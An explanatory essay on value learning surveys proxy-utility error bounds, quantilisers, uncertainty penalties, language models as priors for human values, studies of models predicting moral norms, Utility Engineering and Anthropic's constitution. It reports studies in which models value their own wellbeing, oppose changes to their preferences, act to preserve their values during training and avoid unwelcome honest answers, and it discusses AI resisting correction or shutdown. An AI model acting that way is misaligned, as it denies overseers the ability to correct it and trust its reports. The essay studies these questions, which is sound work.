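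The theorems also depend on a check that counts wrong states and puts no limit on how wrong the worst of them can be. Suppose a proxy $\hat{U}$ is never more than $\epsilon$ away from the true utility $U$ in any state. If $\hat{s}$ is the best state under the proxy and $s^*$ is the truly best one, then

$$U(\hat{s}) \ge \hat{U}(\hat{s}) - \epsilon \ge \hat{U}(s^*) - \epsilon \ge U(s^*) - 2\epsilon$$

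If the railway AI's ratings were all within 0.05 of the human ones, the option it chose would be at most 0.1 worse than the best one available, by human ratings, and it would never choose the crash. A slightly wrong utility function is therefore catastrophic only if it is very wrong about some outcome the AI can bring about. This is less reassuring for ambitious value learning than for narrower systems, because the learner has the least evidence about circumstances that nobody has experienced, and a very capable AI could create many of them.

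A less contrived error than a thin spike can do just as much harm. Marklund and colleagues studied one such error, in which a means gets a little credit as if it were an end.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), however, points out that many errors would be harmless. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that alone gives no reason to expect a catastrophe. A catastrophe would require a more specific error, such as giving far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or caring so much about another goal that achieving it would outweigh that loss. Yudkowsky's claim also allows for harmless errors, since he held only that losing certain parts of human value would ruin the rest. Nobody has shown how likely a learner's remaining errors are to be harmful.

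### Quantilisers

If some error is inevitable, designers could make the AI optimise less hard. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. A 0.1-quantiliser, for example, picks from the top 10%.

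*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple is very likely to be safe even though nobody has inspected the heap, but a maximiser with a faulty measure of quality might pick the rotten one.

A quantiliser makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. In the railway example, suppose that human operators send both trains straight on in 60% of cases, turn only train 2 in 25%, turn only train 1 in almost 15%, and cause a crash in one case in 10,000. The table shows what happens if the AI copies or quantilises their behaviour while still wrongly rating the crash as the best result.

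| Design | Probability of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the operators | 0.0001 | 0.77 |
| 0.1-quantiliser | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| 0.001-quantiliser | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 |

The 0.1-quantiliser does better than the operators because it nearly always chooses their best action, and its error makes a crash only ten times as likely. The 0.001-quantiliser optimises harder and does worse.

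Starting from the operators' habits would help the Boltzmann optimiser too. At a power of 50 it would cause a crash about 2% of the time, compared with 99% when all results start out equally likely. But at a power of 100 it would cause a crash 79% of the time, even from that starting point. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* explains that the Boltzmann optimiser and the quantiliser both maximise a score minus a penalty for departing from the base distribution. The Boltzmann optimiser's penalty depends on an average over all actions, while the quantiliser's depends on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor, so only the quantiliser has a fixed limit on how much more likely any one action can become.

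Taylor proved that the expected cost of a 0.1-quantiliser is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and that the limit for a 0.01-quantiliser is 100 times. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee in terms of a hidden part of the reward that the designers left out. If that part can only lower the score, and lowers it by at most $k$ on average when people act, then

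$$\text{true performance} \ge \text{expected proxy score} - \frac{k}{q}$$

No other strategy that stays equally close to human behaviour has a better guarantee.

The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can also be very good. A few wonderful actions could then offset a few terrible ones in the human average, and the quantiliser might favour the terrible ones. Carey proves that only pure imitation then has a guarantee. Human values are probably closer to this case, since a learner's estimate can be far too low as well as far too high.

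Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot had to move forward without falling but was rewarded for leaning forward. Quantilisers did better than a reward maximiser on all three tasks. A 0.01-quantiliser did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilisers learned from only a sample of human play and could only approximate the behaviour that the theory assumes.

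To stay this safe, the AI can't go far beyond what people would do. To find a plan that a person would think of once in a million attempts, $q$ would have to be about one in a million, and the guarantee would then allow a million times the ordinary risk.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If a 0.1-quantiliser makes ten decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as it would be if a person were acting. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A quantiliser might also build a maximiser to do its work. It would probably avoid this if people would almost never do so, but that depends on having a suitable base distribution. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trustworthy one would come from.

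### Caution in proportion to uncertainty

A value learner could also be more cautious when it is less sure what people want. It could maximise its average estimate of utility minus a penalty that grows with the disagreement among its candidate utility functions.

Suppose the railway AI has five equally likely estimates of human values, all of which give sending both trains straight on a score of 0.9. It then finds a new route, which scores 1 on four of the estimates and 0.6 on the fifth. The new route's average is 0.92, so an ordinary learner would choose it. The standard deviation, which measures how far the estimates spread around their average, is 0.16. If the AI subtracts half of that, the new route scores 0.84, and the AI sends both trains straight on because that still scores 0.9.

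The AI estimates that it has given up 0.02 to avoid a possible mistake. It will give up the most on unfamiliar plans, because its estimates are most likely to disagree about them. Those plans could also improve the most on what people already do.

The penalty protects people only from errors on which the estimates differ. If all five rely on the same wrong model of human mistakes, they may all give a terrible plan the same high score, and the penalty will be zero.

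OATML (2019), a machine learning group at Oxford, tested a related method by training five agents to play *CoinRun*, a video game in which a character can fall into lava, and combining their judgements. Averaging the agents' choices didn't significantly reduce the number of catastrophes. The group suspected that the combined agent acted inconsistently from one moment to the next. However, the agents' uncertainty did help predict whether a catastrophe would happen within a few steps. A jump can take about five steps to end in the lava, and the character can't change course in mid-air, so a warning helps only if it comes before the jump.

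## Language models as a starting point for learning human values

A value learner loses less by being cautious if it starts with a good idea of what people want. In the classical designs, people write the learner's hypotheses and their starting probabilities by hand, and any hypothesis they forget has a probability of zero. A large language model is another possible starting point. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Much of that writing is about what people want, what they regret and what they think of each other.

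An overseer walks to work when she could catch the bus. The designers of the system learning her values thought of two things she might care about, time and fresh air. A language model can suggest others, such as saving the fare, avoiding a colleague or training for a charity walk. Suppose it gives the charity walk a probability of 1%, and her behaviour each morning triples the odds of that explanation. After five mornings, the probability is 71%. With the designers' handwritten prior, it would still be zero, because that prior left out the charity walk.

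Human writing also provides part of a mistake model, because people write at length about procrastination, temptation and misread timetables. Nobody has to list these biases by hand, but the learner still depends on people describing their own errors accurately.

Developers rarely write out such probabilities. When they train a model on human comparisons, the network that scores its answers usually starts as a copy of a pretrained language model. The network begins with whatever that model has learned about people, and the comparisons adjust it. Designers can't check this prior for errors by reading it, as they could with a handwritten one, because it is spread across billions of numbers.

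### Understanding values and caring about them

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) is an early expression of the hope that ordinary training might be enough to align an AI. Wentworth asked whether a powerful system trained only to predict would learn human values along the way, and whether further training on human feedback would then direct it towards those values.

Wentworth's argument relies on natural abstractions, which are concepts that any efficient predictor would use because they summarise so much information. An AI that predicted events on Earth without simulating every brain would need some idea of what people value. Feedback would then only have to pick out a concept the AI already had, which takes far less data than teaching it from nothing. Wentworth later said he was more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values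 themselves are.

The feedback might pick out a similar concept instead of the intended one. "What the person giving feedback will approve of" fits the data at least as well as "what is good for her", and it fits better when she makes a mistake. Wentworth gave about a 10% chance that AI would be aligned if researchers carried on as they were, but he argued that this route might be more likely to work than many purpose-built proposals, including versions of inverse reinforcement learning.

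Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that researchers at MIRI had expected two separate difficulties. The first was to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and the second was to make an AI care about maximising it. Barnett thought GPT-4 showed that the first was easier than they had suggested, because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, even when their words could be interpreted in a less sensible way. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function.

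It mattered to Barnett that people could get these judgements on request, because an AI that understood human values perfectly could still lie or stay silent, and so be no help to its designers. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. In a later post in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he accepted that GPT-4 might only be predicting human morality, but found it more plausible that its good behaviour would generalise much as a person's does. He also acknowledged that this didn't immediately make smarter AI systems easy to align.

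Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He saw the difficulty as getting the same content into its preferences, and argued that the complexity of human values matters at this later step. Training might instil a single yes-or-no fact by luck, but it could get something as detailed as human values slightly wrong in many ways.

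Some readers thought language models had made this step shorter too, since a program could include one line telling the AI to ask GPT what is good. A critic replied that a line telling it to phone a random stranger would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Others objected that a stranger would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know what it was deciding, whereas a language model built into the AI could follow its whole train of thought. This is a fair answer about access to good judgement, but it gives no reason to think the AI would act on that judgement.

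Barnett's standard may also be too low for ambitious value learning. He asked for a function about as good as an average person's judgement, but such a function could still be badly wrong about an outcome that only a very capable AI could produce.

Another participant, Vojta Kovarik, was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences. He thought the problem had always been to make powerful AI systems care robustly, so that their concern for people would survive much stronger optimisation and have no other goals mixed in.

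Some of the disagreement came from two meanings of "human values". Barnett meant the judgements ordinary people give when asked. Researchers at MIRI often meant something closer to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4's answers are direct evidence only about the first. Barnett's argument therefore makes it more plausible that a learner can start near ordinary human judgement, but not that the learner will improve on that judgement or accept correction from people.

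### How well models predict moral judgements

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) measured how good this starting point is. They used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate 37 kinds of behaviour are in 15 situations, and asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each of the 555 combinations, such as laughing at a job interview. Its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were, and they accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings between combinations. Three later models each did better than at least 96% of participants.

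The comparison favours the models, because each person gave her own opinion while the model had to estimate the average. Someone who disagreed with the majority therefore counted as inaccurate. The models also made some large errors, and they often shared them. GPT-4.5 rated the appropriateness of waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0 out of 9, while people rated it at 7.7.

Models are much worse at predicting how societies differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The table shows how much the models' estimates varied between societies, as a share of the real variation. It also shows the average correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies,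 where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Model | Variation between societies | Correlation with real ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. Asking the questions in local languages helped only a little. When the questions named no society, three models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest.

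A prior that is too narrow slows a learner down. If its beliefs follow a normal distribution and it thinks societies differ half as much as they really do, it needs four times as much evidence to move as far from its starting guess as it would with an accurate prior. It would still reach the right answer eventually, since it hasn't ruled anything out. But a model's estimates can vary too little even if it doesn't believe societies are alike, because a careful forecaster who knows little about a country will also stay near the world average. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the questions failed to elicit it. The greater danger for a value learner is that its designers will mistake the narrow spread of estimates for confidence.

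Language models also understate differences within a country. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 simulate 2,012 Singaporeans who had answered a survey that included 19 questions about ethics. The simulated averages were moderately accurate, but the opinions varied too little and the correlations between them were wrong. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models match human judgements of real moral dilemmas when people largely agree, but miss the range of opinion when people disagree. A learner that relied on such a model would have the least information about an overseer's values where she was most likely to differ from other people.

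Models can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* by Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), people and models judged 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the human majority on 88% to 89% of them. For one group of cases, people and models that judged an act wrong also chose reasons from a list that included harm, dishonesty and disrespect. The overlap between two sets of reasons (the number in both divided by the number in at least one) averaged 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model.

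That gap is modest given how much people differ among themselves. The three leading models had an overlap of 0.69 with each other, so consulting several of them would add less variety than consulting several people. The reasons a model gives may also differ from what produced its verdict. If they do, agreement on familiar cases is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

Small changes of wording can expose this problem. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words to alter the meaning. On a scale where negative numbers mean immoral, people rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.9 and cutting it off "to shave him" at 0.5. GPT-4o mini rated them at −3.9 and −3.8. It was a small model even in 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.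 Still, a value learner would need to handle new situations that look like familiar ones but differ morally, and high scores on well-known scenarios don't show whether it can.

### Utility Engineering and its critics

A model that predicts human preferences accurately may have different preferences of its own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure these in 23 language models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made the models choose between pairs of them. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. If a model's utility for outcome $x$ varies from one choice to the next, with mean $m_x$ and standard deviation $s_x$, the probability that it chooses $x$ over $y$ is

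$$P(\text{chooses } x) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two means into a probability. This is much the same method that a value learner uses on people, applied to the AI instead.

Such utilities explained the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes showed circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The models also had some values that no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

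Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the models actively resist change. In experiments, some models have acted to preserve their values during training, and some newer ones still do so when they can influence what their successors learn.

Critics have questioned both the method and what the utilities mean. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of lives between countries but let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference. It gave that answer every time, so the ranking of nationalities disappeared. The original ranking might therefore reflect how a nearly indifferent model breaks ties. Alternatively, training may have taught GPT-4o to give the neutral answer whenever one is available. Choices alone can't distinguish between these explanations,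 just as they can't distinguish a person's values from her mistakes.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences stay consistent when an outcome gets better or worse. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 original outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent model should choose an outcome at least as often after it improves. On average, in 59.5% of the resulting sequences, the model never chose the outcome less often as it improved. The table shows results for three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering.

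| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, the largest | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Larger models didn't reliably do better, but reasoning helped. The test is strict, because a single small dip makes a whole sequence fail, and most sequences did rise overall. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, but their other choices weren't always consistent with those comparisons.

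In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether these preferences affect anything besides the choices. They confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences, then gave the models writing tasks such as essays and grant proposals. The instructions promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know what the model had been promised preferred the work done for an outcome the model favoured 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since simply urging them to try hard led judges to prefer their work 77% of the time.

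Preferences about the work itself seem to have more effect. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then started on the one they chose. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, as *Utility Engineering* had reported. All 20 avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. By the study's scoring, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. That would be a serious fault in a value learner, which may need to tell its overseer that she has misjudged something.

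These results suggest that current models have consistent tendencies, some of them unintended, but they don't establish that a single utility function determines what the models do. This is partly reassuring, because a tendency that appears only in forced choices is unlikely to make a model resist correction. But it also means that good answers to questions about values are weak evidence of how a model will act when it works on its own.

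Mazeika and colleagues propose changing a model's utilities directly. In a trial, they retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly built from US census profiles. This reduced the model's political bias, including on questions outside the training data. The result can only be as good as the simulated citizens, and simulated people tend to disagree less than real ones.

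### Anthropic's constitution

Developers can't yet verify that a model has learned the right values, so they also try to limit the harm if it hasn't. The AI company Anthropic describes its approach in a constitution that it published in January 2026 and uses in training its Claude models. The company relies mainly on explaining values and cultivating judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. It asks Claude to be ethical, but to give higher priority to what the company calls broad safety, which means not undermining people's legitimate ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development.

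Anthropic gives oversight priority over ethics because training is imperfect, and a model could have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. People need to be able to find and fix such flaws. Claude may also have evidence about its own motives that people lack, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they do have. Anthropic doesn't base this priority on a claim that oversight matters more than ethics in the end.

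Suppose developers train 100 models, of which 95 have good values and 5 have bad ones, and nobody can tell them apart. Every model is sure that a certain correction would be a mistake. A good model that resists prevents a loss of 1, and a bad model that resists causes a loss of 50. If models resist whenever they are sure, the good ones prevent a total loss of 95 and the bad ones cause a total loss of 250. It is therefore better for all 100 to accept the correction, even though 95 of them are right about it. If only one model were bad, resisting would prevent a loss of 99 and cause a loss of 50, so it would be better for them to resist. The numbers are invented, but they show why the case for this ranking depends on how well people can check a model's values. Anthropic says it expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases.

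Under the constitution, this priority is meant to hold even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, so as to avoid the problem of fully updated deference. Nayebi's design has the same purpose but uses numerical weights and comes with a proof, whereas Anthropic relies on training a model to accept a priority described in words.

One objection is that the overseers may be mistaken or malicious. The constitution acknowledges that its ranking could rule out resistance in cases where resisting would be ethical. Claude may still refuse to take part in something it considers wrong and argue against it openly, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or try to escape shutdown or retraining. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen it, for example, it should stop helping and become passive. These provisions offer some protection against criminals, but much less against the danger Wei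 Dai describes, that legitimate overseers may sincerely hold distorted values.

Max Harms, who argues for training an AI only to be corrigible, objects that a slightly wrong version of ethics could give the model a reason to resist correction. Anthropic answers that a model with no values except deference would have nothing to restrain it if the deference failed. Neither side has evidence from very capable systems. Harms's design fails if the people in charge aren't good, while Anthropic's fails if the model abandons its ranking of priorities when that ranking conflicts with values it holds strongly.

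Training has to instil the ranking too, and this could fail as it could with any other value. If models can recognise the better of two outcomes and still choose inconsistently elsewhere, they might also state the right order of priorities but not follow it under pressure. However, deference is simpler to learn than all of human ethics, and developers can test it more directly.

Even if people could one day verify that an AI's values were good, they would still have to decide whether to keep the final say. Ambitious value learning, carried out in full, would have the AI carry out tasks, such as finding the overseer a better route to work. The AI would also settle questions that people now settle for themselves, such as how to weigh her welfare against her neighbours' or which of her future selves to favour.
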